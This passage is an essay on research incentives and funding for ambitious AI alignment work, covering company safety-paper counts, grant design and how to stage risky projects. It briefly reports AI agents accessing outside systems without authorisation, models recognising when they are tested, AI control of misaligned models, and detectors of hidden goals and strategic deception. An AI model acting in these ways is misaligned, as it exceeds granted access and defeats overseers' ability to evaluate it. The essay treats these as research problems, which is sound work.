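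People who have left a company can't always speak freely either. Chughtai notes that until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it.

### Leaders' views of alignment

Wentworth described a less visible influence in *The Field of AI Alignment*. In his invented example, the head of an AI company wants to win the race to build AGI but also needs a safety strategy, so he consults two experts. One thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other holds a view that, read generously, might sometimes permit racing. The head adopts the second expert's view, and an even more convenient version of it spreads through the company.

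If this happened, a researcher would see the company change its plans much faster in response to evidence that alignment is easy than to evidence that it is hard. Wentworth's example doesn't show that any company behaves this way. But even a reviewer who thought his essay did more harm than good agreed that people at AI companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to join these companies, argues that every frontier company's strategy is to reach superintelligence through AI that improves itself, and that research that doesn't support this is "strongly selected against". Anthropic's filing gives the claim some support. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will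 not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Even a mathematically sound safety agenda would fit badly with such a plan if it needed a ten-year delay.

Chughtai warned that a new employee's views will probably move towards her colleagues', perhaps without her noticing. He considered this mostly a disadvantage, but the colleagues may be right, since they know things that outsiders don't. A theorist who enjoys mathematics also has a personal reason to believe that only mathematics can make AI safe, so we can't determine how hard alignment is by questioning people's motives.

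### Counts of company safety papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is an early count of what the companies publish. It sorts by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It also considers how each topic could benefit a company through its reputation, its dealings with regulators or the usefulness of its products.

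| Topic | Papers | Main benefit or drawback for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes models more helpful, often quickly |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff; may lead to better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Lets customers use models where errors are costly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | Helps to satisfy regulators |
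| Power-seeking | 3 | Restrictions could make models less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes models more reliable |
| Safety by design, including agent foundations and formal proofs | 2 | Little benefit in the near future |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | Helps to avoid embarrassing leaks |
| Small models deliberately built to misbehave | 1 | Could alarm the public or invite regulation |
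| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Useful for products, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Could make such models safe enough to use |

The four largest topics account for 86% of the papers, and each has a fairly clear commercial benefit. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting research on safety by design, interacting systems and models built to misbehave. They also expected companies to prefer forms of human feedback that already work over speculative ones such as debate.

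Interpretability fits the commercial explanation less well. It accounted for nearly a quarter of the papers, although its benefits to products were indirect. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that the company's history and values might be the reason. The count leaves out unpublished work and does not measure how ambitious the research was.

A later count is broader but no easier to interpret. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers, published up to March 2025, from five companies and six universities. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on tests before release. They argue that companies pay too little attention to harms that appear once people use the products, such as misinformation and bad medical advice. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI mentioned such problems in their titles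 or abstracts. Strauss and colleagues blame this neglect on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with unlikely catastrophes. Wentworth, by contrast, thinks most current alignment research won't prevent a catastrophe because it tackles problems that are too easy, so both could object to some of the same papers.

Finke used an AI model to classify AI companies' publications up to 2025 by title. The share about safety fell at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. But a commenter pointed out that he missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so counting publications can't show what share of their work is about safety.

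The wider field has also moved away from theory. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on attacking or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 figure for agent foundations may represent very few papers, since six out of 34 would give the same percentage, and its share could have fallen even if the number of papers held steady, because the field was growing.

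Company incentives can't directly explain most of this shift. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 2,328 safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of them, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, which together is at most about a tenth. But companies may influence what others study. In Strauss and colleagues' data, company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers.

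### Urgent work and basic research

In 2026, after AI agents accessed outside systems without authorisation, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose.

Both responses add resources to safety work, mostly for problems that current models already cause. Suppose a company has 100 people working on safety, ten of them on long shots, and moves another 150 employees to urgent safety problems. The share working on long shots drops from 10% to 4%, even though the same ten people are still working on them. A researcher would have more reason to worry if the company also moved those ten to the urgent problems.

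Requiring safety cases from AI companies could eventually help ambitious research. Anthropic told investors that models' possible awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If regulators or auditors refused to accept tests that a model could recognise, companies would have a commercial reason to pay for a fundamentally better method. They might instead design tests that are easy to pass, a danger that Delaney and colleagues raised in 2024.

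Companies also publish basic research with no immediate use in a product, such as Anthropic's work on the J-space. Nanda described another case to 80,000 Hours, in which researchers at Google DeepMind found chess problems that its AlphaZero program could solve and grandmasters could not. They extracted a strategic concept from the program and taught it to the grandmasters through a series of lessons, and the grandmasters felt they had learned something new. Nanda knew of no other example of people extracting superhuman knowledge from an AI system, and he expected this to be harder in other subjects than in chess.

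Some staff have considerable freedom. A company researcher who commented on Chughtai's post reported a "shocking amount of research freedom" and said a paper on scaling up sparse autoencoders would not have happened without it, but thought this experience was quite unrepresentative. Freedom can depend on a few senior people, as the members of OpenAI's Superalignment team discovered when their leaders left.

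A retreat from ambition doesn't necessarily come from commercial pressure, either. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one. His reasons were technical. Gao, who has similar access at OpenAI, has made the opposite bet.

### When access is worth the loss of freedom

Many people would defend the emphasis on urgent work because outsiders can do mathematics but cannot retrain an unreleased model or change how a company monitors its agents. On this view, the few people with that access should use it, and long shots should mostly happen elsewhere.

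The two-project example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose an incremental success is worth 6 units inside a company, instead of 3, because developers adopt it immediately. The incremental project's expected value then rises from 2.4 to 4.8, nearly as much as the long shot's 5. The two projects would have equal expected value if an incremental success were worth 6.25 units.

A researcher's own contribution could be much smaller, because someone else might have done the same job. If the next-best candidate would have achieved three-quarters as much, the researcher adds only 1.2 units by joining. Chughtai observed that far more people want these jobs than the companies can hire, but he could not say how much worse the next candidate would be. One commenter thought the next candidate would probably care less about safety, and that a researcher who turned down the job might not find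 funding for other safety work. If so, joining is worth more than 1.2 units.

Work done outside a company can also reach its models later. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, and companies then took it up. Chughtai says that most promising safety agendas began outside the companies and moved into them after early success. This supports a division of labour in which outside researchers start agendas and companies take up the ones that succeed. But that requires enough capable people to stay outside, and he worried that the companies were attracting a whole generation of them. Some long shots also need a frontier model from the start. Inside a company, urgent work may never leave time for these, because each new model brings new faults.

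In May 2024, 80,000 Hours updated its advice on working at frontier AI companies because it had become more concerned about such work. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024) concludes that "it's complicated" and that the answer depends on the role, the company and the person. Teams within one company can differ so much that the prospective team's record is a better guide than the company's reputation.

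### Questions for a prospective team

A candidate can ask the manager these questions, then separately ask a junior team member and someone who has left.

- **How much computing power did the team request last quarter, how much did it get, and who decides when a training run needs the same chips?** She should also ask whether any promise is for a share or a fixed amount. In Gan's scenario, a company's supply doubles every six months, so a fixed amount that starts at 5% of the total would be only 1.25% a year later.
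- **Who can delay or stop a paper, and how many did they stop last year?** She needs to know whether she could describe unpublished work to her next employer, and whether the team publishes negative results.
- **What did the team do in the month before the last major launch?** If everyone tested the new model, she can ask which projects resumed afterwards.
- **What was the team's last failed project, who ended it, and what are its members doing now?** A team that can't name one may be taking few risks. If an experiment refuted the project's main assumption and its members kept their standing, the team can probably tolerate another long shot. If the project ended because a launch needed its staff, the next one could end the same way.

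## Finding or designing funding that tolerates failure

A researcher who can't pursue a long shot at a company needs a funder, and the terms of a grant can matter as much as its size. If the money stops at the first bad result, she has a reason to choose safer work. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out mathematically which terms lead people to try new methods, and concluded that the payer should tolerate or even reward early failure and pay well for long-term success.

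### A two-year example

In Manso's model, a person works for two periods. In each, she can use a familiar method, try a new one or make no effort, and her employer sees only whether she succeeds. The new method is less likely to work at first, but one success would show that it is probably better than the familiar one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the familiar method succeeds in 60% of year-long projects, while the new method has a 45% chance of always succeeding and a 55% chance of always failing. A researcher who uses the familiar method for two years averages 1.2 successes. If she tries the new method first, she can keep it if it works and return to the familiar one if it doesn't, which averages 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.23 successes. The new method is therefore worth trying even though it will probably fail in the first year.

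The next table shows what she can expect to earn under different terms.

| Terms | Familiar method in both years | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for each success | $12,000 | $12,300 |
| $10,000 for each success, but a first-year failure ends the job | $9,600 | $9,000 |
| $20,000 for a success in the second year only | $12,000 | $15,600 |
| $6,000 a year whatever happens | $12,000 | $12,000 |

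When every success earns the same bonus, the new method has only a small advantage, which would disappear if it took slightly more effort. The threat of losing the job makes the familiar method more attractive. If pay depends only on second-year results, a worker has a strong reason to experiment in the first year, because she can use what she learns in the second. Fixed pay removes the penalty for experimenting, but also any financial reason to work hard.

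The worker in Manso's model doesn't mind risk, so she would respond to these terms even if she had plenty of savings. In Gross and Bergstrom's model of hidden effort, by contrast, researchers play safe because they dislike risk.

Paying for failure can make sense when a failure is good evidence that someone tried the new method. In the example, a first-year failure is 1.38 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one (55% against 40%), while two successes in a row are only 1.25 times as likely (45% against 36%). If the new method also takes much more effort, the cheapest effective contract includes a payment for an early failure. It must also pay a lot for two successes, or the researcher could collect the failure payment by doing nothing.

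Manso found that the employer has to commit to the terms for both periods. A series of short contracts costs more and sometimes can't get anyone to try the new method. The employer may even have to keep someone on after a failure when dismissing her would be cheaper. But if idleness is the main danger, the threat of dismissal can help. The results also assume that each period ends in simple success or failure. If a new method could produce a huge success immediately, it might be right to reward that success without waiting.

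### The lemonade-stand experiment

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory in a laboratory with 379 people. Most of them ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district and mentioned that he had never tried another location. The school was the most profitable location, but only for players who also changed the product considerably.

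| Terms | Players at the best location in the last round |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds, but low early profits end the game | 45% |
| The same, with a severance payment if the game ends early | 65% |

Players still made an effort when their first ten rounds didn't count towards their pay. Of these players, 82% kept careful notes, compared with 55% of those on a fixed wage. The first group also made the highest average profits, although they were paid less than players on a fixed wage or a share of all profits.

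The evidence for severance pay is weaker. The last two figures in the table leave out players whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso looked at where all players were after ten rounds, the advantage of severance was no longer statistically significant. Severance did lead players to try other locations more often in those rounds (59% of the time, compared with 47%).

A session of the experiment took about an hour, players saw their profits after every round, and a better location existed. An alignment researcher may wait years for a result and can't know whether there is anything better to find. Researchers in Shanghai and Singapore have registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*. The registry entry lists the study as ongoing, with an end date of April 2026 and no results.

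### The Howard Hughes study

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit, gives biomedical researchers long, flexible support. It chooses people more than projects, and its first review is lenient. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 early-career prize winners who had ordinary NIH grants. According to the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), HHMI appointed these investigators between 1993 and 1995, and the study followed their work through 2006.

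After adjusting for differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI support led to 39% more papers overall and 96% more in the top 1% by citations. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before their appointment. Their topics changed more, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

Publishing 39% more papers of the same quality would also produce 39% more flops, so the extra flops that Azoulay and colleagues took as a sign of riskier projects may reflect only higher output. If the estimates for papers and flops are comparable, flops made up about the same share of papers as they would have without the support. The share of papers in the top 1% rose by about 41%, which is harder to explain by output alone.

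The main objection is that HHMI chose people who were already more successful. The blog Nintil examined the study in detail and compared the two groups before any statistical adjustment.

| Average per researcher | HHMI relative to prize winners, before appointment | HHMI relative to prize winners, by the end of their careers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1.31 times | 1.46 times |
| Papers in the top 5% | 1.76 times | 2.05 times |
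| Papers in the top 1% | 2.28 times | 2.65 times |

Most of the gap existed before HHMI funded anyone. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators, but they could adjust only for what their data recorded. HHMI's committee also interviewed candidates, and the statistical model of its choices explained only 16% of the variation. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may have recognised people who were about to try something new anyway. Using another method that is less sensitive to earlier trends, they estimated the increase in top papers at 43% instead of 96%.

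HHMI also gave its investigators a lot of money, about $1 million a year by Nintil's estimate, so freedom may not explain all of their success. The same doubt applies to the NIH's Pioneer Award, which offers similar freedom for five years. An evaluation of 35 winners found that experts rated their best papers well above those of comparable researchers with ordinary grants. But a random set of ordinary grants costing the same in total would have produced about twice as many papers, and usually more citations. Total citations are a poor measure if a few results matter most, and the evaluation gave no figures for the most-cited papers per dollar.

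The evaluators also found that about 80% of unsuccessful applicants had pursued at least part of their proposed research anyway, and 24% had pursued all of it. A funder who wants to make long shots possible should therefore ask what an applicant would do without the money.

Azoulay himself doubts that HHMI's approach can scale. HHMI supports about 250 investigators, and during the study period it looked for people who had already published an important paper without their mentors. Few alignment researchers have a comparable record. The study gives some support for trusting proven researchers with long grants, but it can't show what would happen if a funder gave newcomers the same freedom.

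### Four ways to fund a long shot

An alignment researcher may be able to find a long personal grant, a programme whose director can move money between projects, a prize, or a small grant that the funder renews if the evidence is good.

| Structure | When the project fails | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Long personal grant | She keeps her income and can change direction | She does little work, or the funder favours famous applicants |
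| Programme director | The director can move her, or her money, to another project | The director rewards friends or protects a favourite idea |
| Prize | She gets nothing | Entrants meet the rules without solving the problem |
| Small renewable grant | The funding ends after a small loss | She chooses tests she is sure to pass, or the funder stops at the first setback |

Karikó's work on mRNA shows the value of flexible money. Franzoni and colleagues report that she submitted more than 20 grant applications and repeatedly failed to get funding. By 1995 she had lost her faculty position because she couldn't bring in money. Reviewers of a 2007 proposal complained that she had too little preliminary data, which is hard to collect without a grant. Weissman paid for some of their early work from an NIH grant that had no direct connection with mRNA. A funder that held him strictly to his original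 plan might have stopped that work.

In alignment, the Astera Institute's support for Steven Byrnes since 2022 seems close to a long personal grant, and it continued through a year of slow progress. But such grants can concentrate money on a few researchers. Canada spent about a sixth of its health research budget on seven-year personal grants, then ended them because they were awarded unequally across genders, subjects and institutions. Nintil found no analysis of whether the grants had led to better science.

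A programme director can back an idea that a committee would reject. Warren Weaver, who ran natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation for over 20 years, told his officers to get to know scientists in their laboratories and even their homes. He distrusted letters of recommendation, which he thought hid people's faults. His method took a lot of time and favoured well-connected people. He also thought it proper to consider a candidate's personality, so someone brilliant but disagreeable could go unfunded.

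A director's power to redirect money can also hurt some grantees. When ARIA cancelled a strand of its Safeguarded AI programme, it may have saved money, but an applicant who had prepared for months got nothing. Before joining such a programme, a researcher should find out whether the director can move her to another project or can only end her contract.

A prize puts nearly all the risk on the researcher. If a year's work costs $200,000 and has a 5% chance of success, the prize has to be $4 million for her to break even on average, and more if she has rivals. Few funders offer that much for one alignment result. Prizes work better for short projects with a clear test, such as improving ARC's algorithm for random networks, or as an extra reward for people who already have a salary.

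Small renewable grants can let a funder try more long shots with the same budget. Suppose a funder has $5 million, each long shot costs $500,000, and 5% succeed. Ten full grants produce 0.5 successes on average. Now suppose the first $50,000 of each grant pays for a test that screens out 60% of the projects that would fail and none that would succeed. The same budget then covers about 20 projects and produces about one success on average. But if the test also screens out half of the projects that would succeed, the average drops to 0.54, only slightly better than with full grants.

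Nintil describes a published model that similarly favours starting many projects and stopping the weak ones early, but objects that researchers decide what to propose after seeing the terms. If they expect a funder to stop projects early, those with ideas that are slow to show results won't apply, and the funder will choose among projects that were low-risk from the start.

### Alignment funding in 2026

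The best available figure for ambitious alignment work is still the Coefficient Giving grantmaker's estimate of about $40 million in a year for mathematical research. The estimate covers only researchers who were trying to reduce the risk of misaligned AI and knew the discussions on LessWrong very well, though that familiarity isn't necessarily required for a grant.

The grantmaker cautioned that the count probably missed some grants, that many of those included were only a few months old, and that other definitions of ambitious work would be reasonable. The figure was meant to give a rough limit on how strongly funders could be discouraging ambition, since $40 million a year is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety, spends. The grantmaker did not claim that the amount was sufficient or that it settled whether funders discourage ambition.

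Total funding also doesn't show the terms of the grants. In Manso's model, $40 million in one-year grants that depend on visible progress could encourage fewer long shots than $20 million in five-year grants. Braun's critic agreed that company jobs discourage ambitious work but did not think funding does. Another participant in that discussion thought ambitious proposals were held to a higher standard and found this reasonable. Braun replied that such proposals rarely have short-term milestones and often come from people whose experience is hard to assess, so they would be difficult to fund in any field.

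Part of the difficulty is finding good judges. The participant who guessed that only a few dozen people could evaluate these proposals added that those people have little time and strong preferences for their own directions. The participant was about 80% confident, but had never witnessed a funding decision on work outside the mainstream. Another commenter said that leading interpretability researchers could review far more proposals than funders send them. If so, funders could judge interpretability proposals better by consulting these researchers more often.

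Governments have also begun to fund this kind of work. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from public, charitable and company partners. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and its topics included mathematical subjects such as complexity theory and game theory. A grant near the top of that range could support one researcher for several years, but an applicant would still need to know what happens to the grant if her main idea fails in the first year.

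### Terms to ask for

People may not believe a funder who says that failure is acceptable. Manso describes how Bank of America turned 25 branches into laboratories for new services and told the team to aim for a 30% failure rate. In the first year only 10% of its experiments failed, because the team feared that the rest of the bank would reject it if too many failed. A researcher can ask whether the funder has ever renewed a grant for someone whose project failed, and can try to get the important terms in writing.

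A funder could guarantee a researcher two years at $150,000 a year, with no results due in the first year. After the second year, the funder would check the work for the kind of evidence both sides described at the start. If the evidence is good enough, the grant would continue for three more years. Otherwise, the researcher would get six more months of funding to write up the work and look for a job.

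If one project in five continues, the average cost is $300,000 + 0.2 × $450,000 + 0.8 × $75,000 = $450,000. A five-year guarantee would cost $750,000, so $9 million could support 20 people on these terms or 12 with the full guarantee. To discourage idleness, the funder could make the final six months' money depend on dated notes and regular conversations with someone who understands the work. The money should not depend on a positive result, because that would again give the researcher a reason to choose a safer project.

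## Structuring the project so that failure still yields something

If a grant continues only when the work has produced agreed evidence, the researcher has to decide at the start what that evidence would be. She can begin by listing every assumption that must hold for the project to succeed. For each one, she estimates how likely it is to hold and how long it would take to test, and uses these estimates to decide what to test first. Before starting, she also names something she could publish after each test and writes down what would make her stop.

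### Listing the assumptions

Suppose a researcher wants to build a detector that reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model outputs a statement it has internally classified as false. The project can succeed only if four independent assumptions all hold.

| Assumption | Chance that it holds | Months to test | What she could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate falsehoods leave a recognisable trace in a small model | 50% | 1 | A labelled collection of falsehoods |
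| The trace remains when developers train the model to evade the detector | 25% | 3 | An account of how models learn to evade detectors |
| The trace is the same in every subject | 50% | 4 | A comparison of subjects |
| The detector works on a very large model | 80% | 8 | The detector, or an account of where it breaks down |

The chance that all four assumptions hold is 5%, the same as for the long shot in the two-project example. Each result in the last column could be useful to others whether or not its assumption holds.

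### Ordering the tests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, starts with whatever lets him learn the most per unit of time about whether a project can succeed. He explains in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* that he used to start with the easiest parts. When he reached the hard part, he would meet an obstacle that forced him to scrap the whole plan and most of the work he had done.

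There is an exact rule for projects in which every step is necessary and the researcher learns only at the end of a step whether it has failed. Let p be a step's chance of success and c its cost in months. Doing step A first costs c₁ + p₁c₂ on average, because she does step B only if A succeeds. Doing B first costs c₂ + p₂c₁. Starting with A is cheaper when

(1 − p₁) ÷ c₁ > (1 − p₂) ÷ c₂

She should therefore start with the step that has the highest chance of failure per month.

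For example, suppose a project needs a one-month test with a 40% chance of success and a six-month build with a 90% chance. The chance of failure per month of work is 60% for the test and about 1.7% for the build. Doing the test first takes 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4 months on average, and doing the build first takes 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 6.9 months. The project has a 36% chance of success in either order, so a researcher with plenty of similar ideas could try about twice as many of them by testing first.

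In the detector project, the tests' chances of failure per month are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 2.5%, so the table lists them in the best order. In that order the project takes 3.5 months on average, versus 12.5 in reverse, and has an 88% chance of ending within four months. The two-project example assumed that both projects take the same time, but a long shot that usually fails this early leaves most of that time for other work.

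The rule sometimes puts an easier step before a harder one. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. The easy task should come first because its chance of failure per hour is 20%, compared with 15% for the hard task.

The order reverses if failure can become obvious at any point during a task. Steinhardt then ranks tasks by ln(1/p) ÷ c, which comes to 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one. The choice of formula matters most for steps that are very unlikely to succeed. For a step with a 5% chance of success, the first formula divides 0.95 by the time required and the second divides 3.0 by it, so a researcher who would notice failure early has a stronger reason to start with that step. Steinhardt warns that these probabilities are made up, and he sorts his own tasks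 only into rough categories. His time estimates are better, with an average error of about 30% when he is in practice.

He expects a larger gain from doing a quick check of every part before building any of them. For instance, preparing a large dataset can take longer than training a model on it, but a researcher can first download a few thousand examples and see whether they have the properties she needs. She can also replace a difficult component with a version that uses information it wouldn't normally have, such as the answers, to find out how well the whole system could perform. In the detector project, she could give the first detector the subject of each statement. If it still can't recognise falsehoods, she has little reason to try the harder version. A theorist can look for a counterexample or run a simulation before attempting a proof.

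Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for more than a year before adopting this approach, and then finished a project every four months on average. He acknowledges that other changes also helped. The arithmetic is better evidence for the rule than one person's record, though it holds only if the tests show whether a step can work.

### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

A failed experiment may be only weak evidence against the idea behind it. To illustrate, Steinhardt says that someone who tries a broad approach once may have tested 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. Steinhardt therefore looks for a reason why every version would fail. He once spent months trying different approaches to a problem before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have worked out from the data he had after a couple of weeks.

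When Steinhardt feels pessimistic about an approach, he tries to prove that it can't work instead of rejecting it out of discouragement. If he can't prove it, he often becomes more optimistic. He is also less keen than most people on publishing negative results, unless the researcher can explain the failure. A bare report that a method didn't work is therefore a poor fallback for a long shot, but an explanation of why it couldn't have worked may save other people from trying similar methods.

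But some ideas never meet a decisive objection, and a researcher who waits for one could continue indefinitely. A lack of success is also evidence against an idea. Suppose an idea has a 40% chance of being workable, and workable ideas take six months on average to produce a result, with the same chance of producing one each month. After six months without a result, the chance that the idea is workable drops to 20%, and after a year to 8%.

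The researcher therefore needs to decide what result would refute the idea and when she will stop if she hasn't found one. In the detector project, she could stop if the detector does no better than chance against a model trained to evade it, or if she has no working detector after six months. A strict condition can also end a good project. If the first test wrongly rejects half of the ideas that would have succeeded, the long shot's chance of success drops from 5% to 2.5%, barely above the 2.4% at which it matches an incremental project of the same length.

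### The price of a fallback

The publishable results in the detector project come from work the project needs anyway, whereas a separate fallback takes time away from the main goal. Suppose the long shot in the two-project example has a fallback worth 2 units, slightly less than an incremental success, and the researcher achieves it in 60% of the cases where the main goal fails.

| Design | Chance of reaching the main goal | Expected value | Chance of having something to show |
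|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 5% | 5 | 5% |
| Fallback that costs nothing | 5% | 6.14 | 62% |
| Fallback that takes some effort from the main goal | 4% | 5.15 | 62% |
| Fallback that takes more effort | 3% | 4.16 | 61% |

In the third row, the expected value is 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 0.6 × 2 = 5.15. The fallback is worth having as long as the chance of reaching the main goal stays above about 3.8%. If that chance is proportional to the time she spends on the main goal, the fallback can take up to 23% of her time.

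The last two rows look almost the same to the researcher, who has something to show about three-fifths of the time in both. For the world, the last row is worse than having no fallback. A researcher worried about her next job could easily spend too much time on the fallback, and a funder who counts papers would encourage her to.

The personal benefit can still be large. To the risk-averse researcher without savings, the long shot is worth as much as a certain reward of 0.25, and the 4% design raises that to 1.48. This is still less than the incremental project's 1.92, so a fallback reduces her need for a guaranteed income but does not remove it.

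### ARC's early test

ARC's programme shows how far a very ambitious project can follow these steps. In an overview for ARC, one of its researchers lists what the plan needs and the progress on each part.

- ARC already has efficient estimates for some kinds of random network.
- It also has to find the structure that training adds to a network and use it to improve the estimates. ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.
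- The estimates have to work for real-world inputs, a problem that ARC has spent very little time on.
- ARC needs a precise definition of the behaviour it wants to reward. The researcher considers this the most neglected part and expects that ARC won't be able to test methods for it for years.

An optional fifth part of the plan would detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. The researcher could not explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could.

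Christiano explains in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has put off one of the later steps, using explanations to improve training, because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all. This agrees with the ordering rule if ARC has no quick way to test the later parts. The definition of good behaviour might be an exception, since a few weeks of thought could expose a problem in it before the rest of the plan is ready.

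The early test is also unusually clear. For the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo, ARC asks for a method of estimating the network's accuracy that does as well as random sampling with the same amount of compute. An estimate for one network could be right by luck, so the method has to do well on average across many copies of the network with slightly altered weights.

ARC had already worked through two smaller networks trained on the same kind of task. It needed only a handful of calculations to explain a 10-parameter network that makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts. It more or less explained a 32-parameter network, where its method roughly matched sampling. In the 432-parameter network, the researchers found a clear pattern in the connections of only five of the 16 internal neurons.

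The researchers used the pattern they had found in that partial work to build a network by hand. It is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained network, although it has 22 internal neurons. ARC has also published fairly general estimation methods for problems that can be written as averages of random products. These results don't depend on the rest of the plan, so they would still be usable if it failed.

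Christiano sees a significant chance that a failure would show within 6 to 12 months, so a year without bad news would be informative. If half of all possible failures would show up in that time (an invented figure), such a year would raise the chance of success from 10% to 18%. If 80% would show up, the chance would rise to 36%. Failure would still be more likely than not, because the year's work would have tested only the first parts of the plan.

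He forecasts when failure would become clear but has not promised to stop by a particular date. He says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that needs more and more computation relative to training as networks grow, but ARC could give up one method after another and still continue the programme. The overview similarly calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag" without saying how long the failure would have to continue.

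ARC used to accept that some facts about a network might have no explanation, so it could have blamed any failure on such a fact. Christiano has removed that excuse, and ARC now expects to explain everything about a network that works in a fully specified environment, such as a game of chess. If it can't, the assumption that explanations exist, or the hope of finding them, will be in doubt. ARC could turn this into a stopping rule by naming a network and a date. For example, it could say that it will reconsider the programme if no method has matched sampling on the 432-parameter network by the end of 2027.

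### Proxy tasks and two-week limits

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind uses much shorter stages. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he calls their testable stand-ins for distant goals "proxy tasks". The team considers a proxy good if success on it would make them believe they were closer to the goal. Their earlier measure of sparse autoencoders does not meet this standard.

A proxy task can also test understanding. In one exercise the team likes, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. A confident but mistaken explanation would fail this test.

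For work driven by curiosity, the team sets a time limit, usually two weeks. Researchers explore whatever interests them, then look for a proxy task, which they may choose based on what they found, to test whether their findings are true and useful. If they can't find one, they try another approach to the same problem or switch to another problem. The team advises extending the limit no more than once, and discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

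A two-week limit suits ideas that show promise quickly. If the chance of an encouraging sign is the same every week, an idea that takes one week on average to show one will do so within two weeks 86% of the time. For an idea that takes three months on average, the chance is only 14%, or 26% with a two-week extension. The team allows longer limits where experiments take longer, and it lets researchers continue if they still have ideas or see progress. A theorist who copied the two-week limit without these allowances would abandon most slow ideas before they had time to show promise.

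### What staged plans can miss

Richard Ngo objected to the DeepMind team that Newton could not have planned mechanics from its eventual uses. This objection applies to any stage that a project passes only by proving useful, but it is weaker against tests of whether an idea is true. Newton could compare his laws with the motion of the planets without knowing what engineers would later do with them. ARC can likewise check whether its estimates match sampling before anyone knows how to use them in training. A researcher with a very original idea could therefore require a correct prediction in the early stages, but not a useful result.

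This answers only part of Ngo's complaint. He also thinks that planning for results within ten years creates a sense of scarcity and tension, and frequent tests of any kind might do the same. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic provides some support for a looser approach. It investigates a question freely and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at exploratory work, but thinks most researchers could not safely relax the limits in the same way. Its own members disagree about how much undirected research the field should do. Nobody has compared the two approaches with similar researchers and problems, so the choice depends largely on how well a person has judged such questions before.

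Another danger is that intermediate results gradually replace the goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only a model's explicit admissions, such as a written plan to lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark while missing every strategic deception. If the grant's renewal depends on the benchmark, the researcher has a reason to keep raising the score.

ARC could face a milder version of this. Its work on random networks divides easily into separate problems, and the overview suggests giving one academic the extension to transformers and another the extension to Turing machines, each of which could yield a paper. The overview's author believes that ARC still learns important lessons from every new kind of network. But ARC could keep publishing such results for years without finding out whether it can explain a trained network, which is the part most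 likely to fail.

One safeguard is to re-estimate the chance of reaching the main goal after each stage. In the detector project, passing the first test should raise the estimate from 5% to 10%, the second to 40% and the third to 80%. If a stage succeeds but the researcher can't honestly raise her estimate, she should replace that stage before she spends more time on it, even if it produced a paper.
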